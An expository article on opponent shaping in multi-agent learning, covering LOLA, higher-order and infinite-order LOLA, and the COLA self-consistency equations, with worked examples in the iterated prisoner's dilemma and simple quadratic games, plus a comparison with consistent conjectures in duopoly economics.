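# The inconsistency in LOLA's model of other learners, and consistent opponent shaping

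## What LOLA assumes about the other learner

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, is a rule for training an agent alongside other agents that are also learning. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its behaviour as if the other agents' behaviour were fixed. A LOLA agent predicts how the other agent will adjust next and chooses its own adjustment partly to influence that step. Influencing another agent's learning in this way is called opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* and found that two LOLA agents usually learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which ordinary learners end up betraying each other.

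However, each LOLA agent predicts the other's behavior by assuming that it is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) formally defined when two learning rules predict each other correctly, and proposed Consistent LOLA, a method that trains neural networks to meet this definition.

### Differentiable games and where learning should stop

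The setting is a differentiable game with two players. Each player controls a vector of real numbers, θ₁ or θ₂, which might be the weights of a neural network or a few log-odds. Each tries to lower its own loss, L₁(θ₁, θ₂) or L₂(θ₁, θ₂). Both losses depend on both vectors and can be differentiated twice. Papers on reinforcement learning often use returns, which players try to maximise. A return is a loss with the sign flipped, so a return of −1 is a loss of 1.

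Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own loss and treats the other player as fixed. The naive steps of the two players are

n₁ = −α ∇₁L₁  and  n₂ = −α ∇₂L₂,

where α is the step size. In LOLA the same symbol also stands for the look-ahead rate, the step size that a player assumes for the other player's update. The assumed and the actual rate need not agree, as Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, points out. Willi and colleagues set them equal for both players. That is a simplification, but a useful one here: if a LOLA agent has the other's step size right and still mispredicts the step, the fault must lie in the learning rule it assumes.

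The usual target for learning in games is a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show why this is a poor target for gradient learners. Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and both have the loss xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because when either variable is zero, the loss is zero whatever the value of the other. But if x rises from zero while y falls by the same amount, both losses decrease without limit. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and a sensible learner should not settle there.

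Letcher and colleagues instead use the stable fixed point. Let ξ = (∇₁L₁, ∇₂L₂) be the vector of the two gradients, and let H be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. A point is fixed if ξ = 0 there, so that naive learners do not move from it. It is stable if H is also positive semi-definite, meaning that vᵀHv is never negative for any direction v. In the xy game, H has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so vᵀHv = −2 for v = (1, −1), and the origin is not stable. With a single player and an invertible H, the stable fixed points are the local minima that the second-derivative test detects. Letcher and colleagues assume that H is invertible for their convergence results.

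The definition also retains points that should count as stable. If the second loss is −xy instead, one player's gain is the other's loss (Willi and colleagues call this the Hamiltonian game). In this game, vᵀHv is zero in every direction and the origin is a stable fixed point. Naive learners still fail to reach it, because each computes its gradient as if the other's parameter were fixed, when both change at every step. With step size α, each joint step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², so they spiral outwards for any α.

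### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent lowers its loss as that loss will be after the other player has moved. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will take the naive step n₂, and so replaces L₁(θ₁, θ₂) with the shifted loss L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + n₂). Since n₂ is the gradient of a function of both players' parameters, it changes when θ₁ changes. Player 1 differentiates through that dependence as well. This gives the exact LOLA update:

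Δθ₁ = −α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + n₂(θ₁, θ₂)) ].

Foerster and colleagues worked with a first-order approximation of the shifted loss, L₁ + n₂ᵀ∇₂L₁, which is accurate when n₂ is small. Differentiating it with the product rule gives the Taylor LOLA update, in which ∇₁₂ stands for the matrix of mixed second derivatives:

Δθ₁ = −α [ ∇₁L₁ + (∇₁₂L₁) n₂ + (∇₁n₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁ ].

The first term is player 1's own gradient, the same one a naive learner follows. The second, usually called the middle term, corrects that gradient for the place where player 2 is about to be. The third is the shaping term. It contains ∇₁n₂, the derivative of the other player's step with respect to one's own parameters, and it pushes θ₁ in whatever direction makes player 2's next step more favourable to player 1. Writing out n₂ shows how the terms scale:

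Δθ₁ = −α ∇₁L₁ + α² (∇₁₂L₁) ∇₂L₂ + α² (∇₁₂L₂) ∇₂L₁.

Both corrections carry a factor of α², against α for the plain gradient.

The literature uses the name LOLA for two slightly different updates, one with the middle term and one without. Foerster and colleagues dropped the term because they were interested in shaping, and left the effect of including it to future work. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) restored it with an estimator that lets an agent differentiate the shifted objective directly from sampled play, with every dependency intact. Letcher and colleagues then kept the term on purpose. Together with the agent's own gradient, it makes up an older rule, LookAhead, which predicts the other player's step without trying to influence it and leaves stable fixed points where they are. Willi and colleagues use all three terms, but *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable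 games* (2024) still presents the two-term version as the LOLA update.

LOLA's cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma depends on the shaping term, not the middle term. LOLA learned to cooperate without the middle term in the original experiments and with it in those of Letcher and colleagues. LookAhead, which lacks only the shaping term, mostly defects.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

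In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues turned into losses, the outcomes of one round are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting saves a player one unit whatever the other player does. If both defect for this reason, each loses 2 units, when each would have lost only 1 if both had cooperated. In the iterated version, the players repeat the round indefinitely, so each can respond to what the other did before. Later rounds are discounted, here by a factor of 0.96 per round.

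Foerster and colleagues used policies that depend only on the previous round. Each policy therefore consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With so few parameters, they could calculate each player's expected loss and all its derivatives exactly.

Tit-for-tat is one such policy. It opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player who always cooperates loses 1 per round, while one who always defects loses nothing in the first round and 2 in every later round, a discounted average of 1.92. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and neither can gain by deviating. Naive learners usually reach permanent mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, with an average loss of 2.

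The shaping term can lead to cooperation because it accounts for how an agent changes the other's incentives. Suppose player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after player 2 has cooperated. Player 2's gradient now points more towards cooperation, and player 2's cooperation lowers player 1's loss. A naive learner's update has no term for this benefit.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs for each kind of pairing, some with exact gradients and some with gradients estimated from sampled play:

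| Pair of learners | Tit-for-tat | Average return per step (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

The return column is safer to rely on than the percentage column. Foerster and colleagues describe the percentage as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat. It cannot be the share of pairs that ended up cooperating, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had done so, their mean return would have been about −1.79. A return of −1.06 almost certainly means that agents cooperated in nearly every run.

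These agents had no built-in reciprocity, and each minimised only its own loss. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) records that the result surprised the researchers, because other trained agents in this game defected continuously. The result held up when Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the exact-gradient experiment with the original payoffs in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, getting −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

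The 2017 result is more fragile than those figures suggest. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reproduced it in a closely related game, using the same kind of five-number policy. When they re-expressed those policies in different coordinates, through an invertible transformation that leaves the set of available policies unchanged, LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat at all. With neural-network policies, it failed when the reward for cooperating was low. So the 2017 result shows that shaping can produce reciprocity in a small policy space with well-chosen parameters, but it is much weaker evidence about larger policy spaces.

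### Two agents, two false predictions

The pairs that cooperated were pairs of LOLA agents. Player 1 computed its update on the assumption that player 2 was about to take the naive step −α∇₂L₂. Player 2 was also running LOLA, so the step it actually took was

Δθ₂ = −α ∇₂ [ L₂(θ₁ + n₁, θ₂) ].

Player 2 made the same mistake about player 1. Each agent's model of the other leaves out shaping, even though both agents are doing it. This inconsistency is present whenever two LOLA agents play each other, even if each knows the other's parameters, loss and step size exactly.

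Subtracting the predicted step from the actual one gives the size of the mistake. To leading order, player 1's error about player 2 is

Δθ₂ − n₂ ≈ α² [ (∇₂₁L₂) ∇₁L₁ + (∇₂₁L₁) ∇₁L₂ ].

These are just player 2's middle term and shaping term, the parts of its update that player 1 leaves out of the forecast.

The Hamiltonian game, with losses xy and −xy, makes this concrete, and there the formula is exact. Player 1 expects y to change by αx. Player 2's LOLA step changes it by αx − 2α²y. Starting from x = y = 1:

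| Look-ahead rate α | Change in y that player 1 predicts | Change in y that player 2 makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |

When the look-ahead rate α is 1, player 1 predicts the wrong direction for player 2's step. Player 2 expects x to fall by 1, but it falls by 3. When α is 0.01, player 1's forecast is off by about 2 per cent. The error shrinks with the square of α and the step shrinks in proportion to α, so the error relative to the step goes to zero as α does.

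Willi and colleagues observed the same trend in another small game with quadratic losses. They measured the squared gap between LOLA's update and the correct response to a LOLA opponent, averaged over 1,000 random pairs of parameters. The average was 128 at a look-ahead rate of 1, 0.08 at a rate of 0.1, and about 0.00001 at a rate of 0.01.

A small enough look-ahead rate α makes LOLA's predictions nearly true, but only by turning LOLA into naive learning. The shaping term shrinks at the same rate as the error, because the error consists partly of the other player's shaping term. When α is large enough for LOLA to do something useful, its model of another LOLA agent is noticeably wrong. When Willi and colleagues ran the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method they compared, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection.

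LOLA's assumption that the other agent is a naive learner is not obviously harmful when it is false. Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA agent with an actual naive learner, so that the assumption was correct. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 per step and the naive learner −1.54. Two LOLA agents, each wrong about the other, averaged −1.04 each, so the false assumption coincided with a better outcome for both agents in this game. It may be harmful in other games. Letcher and colleagues found one in which two LOLA agents both end up worse off because each acts as if the other will give way, and earlier work suggested that the inconsistency might be the cause.

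*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's assumption that it knows the opponent's learning rule among the method's main limitations, and the LOLA agent that Lee and colleagues entered in their 2026 tournament still expected every opponent to make a naive update. Foerster and colleagues had considered an obvious fix, replacing the naive step in the forecast with a LOLA step. An agent built that way correctly predicts the update of an ordinary LOLA agent, but it still mispredicts the update of a copy of itself.

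## Higher-order LOLA and its limit

If a player that expects a LOLA step mispredicts a copy of itself, it could instead expect the copy's step, then the step of a player that expects the copy's step, and so on. Foerster and colleagues called the first of these extensions higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues later defined the whole sequence, which they abbreviate to HOLA, and studied what happens as the order increases.

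### The recursion

Let h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ be the step that player 1 takes at order n, and h₂⁽ⁿ⁾ the step that player 2 takes (the bracketed number is the order, not a power). Order 0 is naive learning, so h₁⁽⁰⁾ = n₁ and h₂⁽⁰⁾ = n₂. Each further order comes from the one below it:

h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = −α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂⁽ⁿ⁾) ]

h₂⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = −α ∇₂ [ L₂(θ₁ + h₁⁽ⁿ⁾, θ₂) ].

This is the exact LOLA update with the other player's order-n step in place of the naive one. Naive learning fits the same pattern with a predicted step of zero. For player 1, the first three orders are:

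| Order | What player 1 expects player 2 to do | Player 1's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | Stay put | −α ∇₁L₁ |
| 1 (LOLA) | Take a naive step | −α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + n₂) ] |
| 2 | Take a LOLA step | −α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − α ∇₂[ L₂(θ₁ + n₁, θ₂) ]) ] |

The formula for order 2 is easiest to read from the inside out. Player 1 assumes that player 2 expects it to take its naive step n₁, although it will not actually take that step. It works out how player 2 would respond to n₁ and try to influence it. Then it chooses the change in θ₁ that does best given that response.

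Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, a master's thesis, gives the Taylor version of the same step:

h₁⁽²⁾ ≈ −α ∇₁L₁ + α² ∇₁(∇₂L₁ · ∇₂L₂) − α³ ∇₁(∇₂L₁ · ∇₂(∇₁L₂ · ∇₁L₁)).

The terms in α and α² are Taylor LOLA in more compact notation. The α³ term is player 1's response to player 2's shaping. Its innermost product, ∇₁L₂ · ∇₁L₁, measures how much player 1's naive step would help player 2. A LOLA player 2 adjusts θ₂ to increase that help. This adjustment also changes L₁, and player 1 adjusts θ₁ to make that change as favourable to itself as it can.

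### One level short

A player of order n has the right model of an opponent of order n − 1. If both players are of order n, each therefore underestimates the other by one level, and moving both up a level leaves them in the same position. What can change is the size of the mistake. In the Hamiltonian game, with losses xy and −xy, the recursion is short enough to do by hand. Starting from x = y = 1, player 2 changes y by these amounts:

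| Order of player 2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.078 | −0.25 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.0784 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.07844 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.07843 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | 0.07843 | −0.0625 | −11 |

When two players of equal order meet, player 1's prediction of player 2's step is the value one row above the step player 2 actually takes. At α = 0.1, the prediction error falls quickly with order, from 0.02 for two LOLA players to 0.002 for two second-order players and 0.0004 for two third-order players. The error generally shrinks this way when α is small, because going from order n − 1 to order n changes the step by an amount that scales with αⁿ⁺¹. At α = 1, the error grows instead, from 2 for two LOLA players to 8 for two sixth-order players.

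### What each order costs

A naive step uses first derivatives of the losses. LOLA differentiates the other player's naive step, so it needs second derivatives. Second-order LOLA differentiates a LOLA step, so it needs third derivatives. In general, order-n LOLA needs derivatives of order n + 1. The definition of a differentiable game guarantees only first and second derivatives, so higher-order LOLA requires smoother losses.

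Foerster and colleagues found the third derivatives manageable in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate expected returns exactly. They warn that the third-order terms are usually too noisy to compute well when an agent has to estimate derivatives from sampled play. The estimator in *DiCE* is correct on average for derivatives of any order, but its individual estimates can still be noisy. Subtracting reference values, called baselines, from the returns can reduce this noise. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the original estimator cannot use baselines for derivatives above the first order, and proposes a version that can.

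The derivative order rises because of the shaping. Liu and Pavel (2022), in *Recursive Reasoning in Minimax Games*, built a similar hierarchy without shaping for two-player zero-sum games. Their players also predict each other's step level by level, but each treats the prediction as fixed and evaluates only its own gradient at the predicted point, so every level needs only first derivatives. Liu and Pavel proved that the levels converge when the learning rate is below 1/(2K), where K bounds how quickly the players' gradients can change. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum.

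That argument does not apply to higher-order LOLA. Each order depends on both the value and the derivative of the previous prediction, and two predictions can be almost equal while their derivatives are very different. Dropping the derivative restores the guarantee, but the result is a many-level LookAhead, which does not shape opponents.

### Does it pay to climb?

If second-order LOLA could exploit LOLA, every player would have a reason to move up, and the next order might exploit second-order LOLA in turn. Foerster and colleagues looked for the start of such an arms race in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. They paired naive and LOLA learners with opponents of order 0, 1 and 2. These are the average returns per step, with the row player's first:

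| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Against a LOLA opponent, a naive learner gets −1.54, a second-order learner −1.17 and another LOLA learner −1.04, so LOLA is the best of these three responses to LOLA. Foerster and colleagues concluded that the higher order brought no gain. They also suggested, without claiming a proof, that a pair of LOLA learners might be a stable equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules.

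The second-order learner in the bottom right cell correctly modelled its opponent's learning rule, yet it did worse than a LOLA learner with the wrong model, and it also lowered its opponent's return. One likely reason is that every rule on the ladder optimises the loss only one step ahead, whereas the table shows the players' returns after many steps. A more accurate forecast of the next step need not improve those returns.

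Still, this is thin evidence for a claim about all orders of LOLA. It comes from one game at one step size, and the step size determines how much the orders differ. The table also gives no standard deviations. In the main experiment, runs with two LOLA learners had a standard deviation of 0.19, so confirming a gap of 0.13 would take a fair number of runs. The experiment stops at order 2, and there is no result for two second-order learners playing each other. That pairing would show whether players do better when both move to a higher order, which matters more for consistency than whether one can exploit the other.

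Later work showed that a different kind of learner can exploit LOLA. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by trial and error to choose its policy after each of its opponent's updates, with the aim of scoring well across 100 updates. Against LOLA, the agent averaged −0.73 and held LOLA to −2.09, which is worse than mutual defection. They trained this agent with a genetic algorithm. When they used a standard reinforcement learning method instead, the two players cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. The lack of an incentive to move from LOLA to second-order LOLA is therefore little evidence that LOLA is safe from exploitation in general.

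### Letcher's analysis of the second order

Letcher tried the higher order in a game where LOLA does badly, to see whether a better model of the opponent would fix it. In what Letcher calls the humility game, the losses are

L₁ = (x + y)²/2 − 10x  and  L₂ = (x + y)²/2 − 10y.

The game rewards each player for making its own parameter large, but penalizes both if the sum is large. Naive learners that start with equal parameters settle at x = y = 5, a Nash equilibrium where both losses are zero. LOLA learners overshoot this point because each assumes that the other will respond to an increase by lowering its own parameter. At α = 0.05, both parameters settle at about 5.28, and each learner has a loss of about 3.

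Letcher found that second-order learners, who expect the overshoot, settle at about 5.23 rather than 5, with a loss of about 2.4 each. This is better than LOLA but still worse than naive learning. Continuing the Taylor calculation gives a loss of about 2.5 at order 3 and at every higher order.

Letcher gives two reasons. First, the levels are mismatched, since a second-order learner assumes its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner when the opponent is also second-order. Second, learners of every order differentiate through the other player's step as if that player could react to their new parameters immediately. Both players actually move at once, so each can only react at the following step. Raising the order doesn't correct this timing error. The humility game suggests that the timing error causes much of the loss, since the loss remains even when the gap between levels has almost disappeared.

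Letcher also tried a "soft" second-order learner. It expects the other player to take a LOLA step but treats that step as fixed when it computes its own gradient, so it does not try to shape the other player. In the humility game, two such learners reach slightly negative losses, which is better for both than the equilibrium at 5. Letcher proved more generally that if certain matrices of mixed second derivatives are invertible and soft second-order learners move away from a Nash equilibrium, both losses fall by an amount of order α³ when α is small enough. These learners still do not stay at the game's fixed points, because the step they predict for the other player contains a shaping term. Letcher left open whether they converge in general.

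### The limit

Since equal orders are always one level apart, the natural next question is what happens when the order grows without end. For any given pair of parameters (θ₁, θ₂), the recursion produces a sequence of steps, one for each order. If that sequence converges for every pair of parameters, Willi and colleagues call the limiting rule infinite-order LOLA, or iLOLA:

iLOLA(θ₁, θ₂) = lim (h₁⁽ⁿ⁾, h₂⁽ⁿ⁾) as n → ∞.

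This limit is pointwise, so the sequence must converge at each pair of parameters but may converge more slowly at some than at others.

There is no missing level between two iLOLA learners, because each expects the other to take the limiting step and the other does take it. In the Hamiltonian game at α = 0.1, starting from x = y = 1, player 1 expects y to change by about 0.0784, and it does. Willi and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in general if both the steps and their derivatives converge. An iLOLA learner is still wrong about a naive learner or an ordinary LOLA learner.

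The first of two obstacles to using iLOLA in practice is that the limit may not exist. In the Hamiltonian game at α = 1, the steps swing back and forth and grow without bound, so iLOLA is undefined. Willi and colleagues prove that the sequence also fails to converge at α = 1 in the Tandem game, which is closely related to the humility game. A smaller α can make the sequence converge, but it also weakens the shaping.

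The other obstacle is that higher orders can require higher derivatives of the losses. When the losses are quadratic, every derivative above the second is zero, so high orders take little more computation than low ones. The losses in the iterated prisoner's dilemma have nonzero derivatives of every order, so each additional order of accuracy requires another order of differentiation. The number of orders a learner needs depends on the look-ahead rate α. In the Hamiltonian game, two more orders cut the remaining error by a factor of 50 at α = 0.1, but only by half at α = 0.5. The limit is therefore hardest to reach at the look-ahead rates where shaping has the most effect.

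## The self-consistency condition

Two iLOLA learners predict each other correctly, but the definition of iLOLA depends on an infinite sequence of less accurate learners, and that sequence may not converge. Willi and colleagues therefore expressed this mutual accuracy directly, as a pair of equations without orders or limits. These equations can be applied to any pair of learning rules, regardless of how the rules were derived.

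### The two equations

An update function takes both players' current parameters and returns one player's parameter change. Let f₁ be player 1's update function and f₂ player 2's. Willi and colleagues call the pair consistent at look-ahead rate α if, for every θ₁ and θ₂,

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₁ [ L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂)) ]

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = −α ∇₂ [ L₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂) ].

Player 1's step f₁ is a gradient step on the loss player 1 will have after player 2 takes the step f₂. The gradient accounts for how f₂ changes with θ₁. Player 2's step f₂ is defined in the same way, with player 1 expected to take the step f₁. Each function is both one player's actual step and the other player's prediction of it, so neither player can be wrong about the other's step.

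In a consistent pair, both players shape each other and predict each other's steps correctly, so a correct prediction by only one player is not enough. A LOLA learner paired with a naive learner satisfies player 1's equation, because the LOLA learner correctly expects the other player to take a naive step. But the pair fails player 2's equation, because the naive learner ignores the LOLA learner's upcoming step.

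The Hamiltonian game, with losses xy and −xy, is simple enough to solve. The equations become

f₁ = −α (y + f₂ + x ∂f₂/∂x)

f₂ = α (x + f₁ + y ∂f₁/∂y),

and Willi and colleagues give the solution

f₁ = −α (y + 2αx) / (1 + 2α²)  and  f₂ = α (x − 2αy) / (1 + 2α²).

At the starting point x = y = 1 with α = 0.1, player 2's step is 0.08/1.02, or about 0.0784, and higher-order LOLA converges to the same value. With α = 1, higher-order LOLA has no limit, but the formulas still give a step of −1 for x and −1/3 for y, and each player correctly predicts the other's step.

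### The LOLA operator

The right-hand sides of the two equations make sense for any pair of update functions, consistent or not. Willi and colleagues use them to define the LOLA operator, Ψ. It takes a pair f = (f₁, f₂) and returns the two shaping responses: the step player 1 would take if it expected player 2 to update by f₂, and the step player 2 would take if it expected player 1 to update by f₁.

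Since h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = Ψ(h⁽ⁿ⁾), higher-order LOLA is this operator applied over and over, starting from naive learning. A consistent pair is one that the operator leaves unchanged:

Ψ(f) = f.

Such an f is a fixed point of Ψ. It is a pair of functions, unlike the fixed points of the game, which are parameter values.

The difference between f and Ψ(f) measures how far a pair is from consistency, and COLA trains neural networks to make it small. For two learners of order n, this difference is the change in their steps from order n to order n + 1.

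Repeating an operation is one way to look for its fixed point, but it can fail even when a fixed point exists. The equation z = 1 − 2z has the solution 1/3, but putting 0 into the right-hand side and feeding each result back in gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. The same thing happens in the Hamiltonian game when α is large, although the consistent pair exists at every α. Starting from naive learning, every two applications of Ψ multiply the difference from the consistent pair by −2α². The orders therefore converge when α is below 1/√2, about 0.71, and above that they overshoot by more each time.

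### Why iLOLA is consistent

When the orders converge, one would expect the limit to be a fixed point of Ψ. Willi and colleagues prove this assuming that the steps h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ and h₂⁽ⁿ⁾ converge at every parameter pair to limits h₁ and h₂, and that the derivative of each player's step with respect to the other player's parameters converges to the derivative of the limiting step.

To see how the proof works for player 1, fix a parameter pair. The aim is to show that Ψ₁(h), player 1's response to the limiting step of player 2, equals h₁. Since Ψ₁(h⁽ⁿ⁾) is h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, the gap between them can be split for any order n:

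Ψ₁(h) − h₁ = [Ψ₁(h) − Ψ₁(h⁽ⁿ⁾)] + [h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − h₁⁽ⁿ⁾] + [h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ − h₁].

The left-hand side does not depend on n, so if all three brackets on the right go to zero as n grows, the left-hand side must be zero.

The bracket h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ − h₁ goes to zero because h₁ is the limit of the steps. The bracket h₁⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ − h₁⁽ⁿ⁾ goes to zero because consecutive steps approach the same limit. That leaves Ψ₁(h) − Ψ₁(h⁽ⁿ⁾), the difference between player 1's response to the limiting step and its response to the order-n step. The chain rule shows what goes into a response:

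Ψ₁(f) = −α [ ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) + (∇₁f₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) ].

Here ∇₁L₁ and ∇₂L₁ are the ordinary partial gradients of L₁, taken at the point where player 2 will be after its step. As n grows, that point approaches θ₂ + h₂, and because the gradients of L₁ are continuous, they approach their values there. The remaining factor, ∇₁h₂⁽ⁿ⁾, is the derivative of player 2's step, and it converges by the assumption about derivatives. Every factor therefore converges to the right value, so the last bracket goes to zero and Ψ₁(h) = h₁. The argument for player 2 is identical.

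The proof needs the slopes of the steps to converge as well as the steps themselves, because functions can converge while their slopes do not. For example, the function sin(nz)/n shrinks to zero everywhere as n grows, but its slope at z = 0 is 1 for every n. If player 2's steps converged in this way, player 1 would respond at every order to a slope that the limiting step does not have. iLOLA would still exist by its definition, but the proof would not show that it was consistent.

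In games with quadratic losses, the assumption about derivatives holds automatically. The step at every order is then a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. If these functions converge everywhere, their coefficients converge, and so do their derivatives. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, convergence of the derivatives is a separate condition.

Willi and colleagues also define a Taylor version of consistency, which replaces the shifted loss in player 1's equation with the approximation L₁ + f₂ᵀ∇₂L₁ and makes the matching change for player 2. The limit of higher-order Taylor LOLA satisfies these equations under the same two assumptions. The proof is shorter because the gradients of L₁ are evaluated at the current parameters, so only f₂ and its derivative change with n. The exact and Taylor conditions coincide when each loss is linear in the other player's parameters, as in the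 Hamiltonian game, but in general they have different solutions.

### Whether a consistent pair exists

The consistency equations are partial differential equations, because their unknowns are two functions, f₁ and f₂, and they contain the derivatives of those functions. Solving them separately at each parameter pair is impossible, because f₁ at one point depends on how f₂ changes around that point, which in turn depends on f₁ nearby. There is also no boundary condition, such as a known step at some starting point, to pick out one solution from several.

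The usual way to guarantee that an operator has a unique fixed point is to show that it always brings any two inputs closer together by some fixed factor. Applying the operator repeatedly then converges to the same point from any start. Ψ is not guaranteed to do this because it differentiates its inputs. Liu and Pavel's convergence proof does not cover higher-order LOLA for the same reason.

A consistent pair can fail to exist even in a very simple game. Suppose both players have the loss xy and α is exactly 1/√2. On the line y = 0, the consistency equations reduce to

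f₂ = −α (x + f₁)  and  f₁ = −α (f₂ + x ∂f₂/∂x).

Write g(x) for the value of f₂ on this line. Substituting for f₁ and using α² = 1/2 gives, wherever x is not zero,

g′(x) − g(x)/x = √2.

At x = 0, the same substitution gives g(0) = g(0)/2, so g(0) = 0. Therefore g(x)/x approaches g′(0) as x approaches zero. If g′ is continuous, g′(x) also approaches g′(0), so the left-hand side approaches zero, but it should equal √2. So no pair of update functions with continuous derivatives is consistent in this game at this look-ahead rate.

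The game has a consistent pair at every other positive rate, and in that pair player 2's step is α(2αy − x)/(1 − 2α²). The denominator approaches zero as α approaches 1/√2, so the steps grow without bound.

The consistency equations can also have more than one solution. The Hamiltonian game has only one consistent pair of linear functions, but the Tandem game has two at every positive α, so the equations alone do not always determine what a "consistent" learner would do.

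In 2022 Willi and colleagues listed the existence of solutions in general games as an open question. The xy example shows that some games have no solution at some rates. Which games have a consistent pair, and at which rates, still seems to be open, including for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Training a network until it nearly satisfies the equations would not settle the question, because the error can be small even when no exact solution exists.

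### What consistency does not say about a rule

Consistency is a property of the players' learning rules, whereas a Nash equilibrium is a property of their parameters and can be checked without knowing how the players reached them. Two naive learners can therefore be at a Nash equilibrium even though their learning rules are inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because learners can start with terrible policies and the consistency equations determine only their next step.

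A consistent rule also isn't necessarily the best one to use. The equations only require f₁ to be a gradient step on player 1's loss one step ahead, given f₂. They don't compare f₁ with the other rules player 1 could have adopted, and one of those might do better against the same f₂ in the long run.

How accurately each player predicts the other also depends on the other's rule. In a game with two consistent pairs, even two consistent learners can mispredict each other if player 1 takes its rule from one pair and player 2 from the other. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a pair beforehand or happen to learn the same one.

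### Consistent conjectures in economics

Economists used a similar condition long before anyone applied it to learning algorithms. In a duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price each one gets falls as the other produces more. A firm deciding whether to expand may have a belief about how its rival would respond, which economists call a conjectural variation, or conjecture. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to a 1924 textbook by Arthur Bowley, which predates the Nash equilibrium.

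Conjectures alone cannot rule out any outcome, because some set of beliefs would make the firms stay there. According to *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025), economists therefore added the requirement that the beliefs be correct. Under the paper's definition, which it takes from a 1981 paper by Timothy Bresnahan, a conjecture is consistent if it matches the rival's actual reaction to small changes around the equilibrium.

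Each firm must be right about how its rival would react, not just about what its rival does. If each firm had to be right only about its rival's actions, an ordinary Nash equilibrium would qualify, with each firm believing that the other never reacts. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, cite a result of this kind from Başar and Olsder's textbook on dynamic games. Bresnahan's condition excludes the belief that a rival never reacts if the rival would in fact react. The condition for learning rules is stricter still, because it must hold at every parameter pair, not only near an equilibrium.

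Leppänen (2017), in *Evolutionarily stable conjectures and other regarding preferences in duopoly games*, derives the consistent conjecture for a duopoly in which firm i produces xᵢ, sells at the price a − xᵢ − bxⱼ and has costs of cxᵢ². Let r be the change that a firm expects in its rival's output for each extra unit of its own. If the rival holds the same conjecture, its real reaction is −b/(2 + 2c + br). Setting this equal to r gives a quadratic equation, and the solution between −1 and 1 is

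r = −[1 + c − √((1 + c)² − b²)] / b.

With a = 2, b = 0.95 and c = 0.05, values that Leppänen uses for a plot, r is about −0.63. The model then gives these outcomes:

| Conjecture of both firms | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| The rival matches any change (r = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The rival does not react (r = 0) | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Consistent (r = −0.63) | 0.82 | 0.30 |

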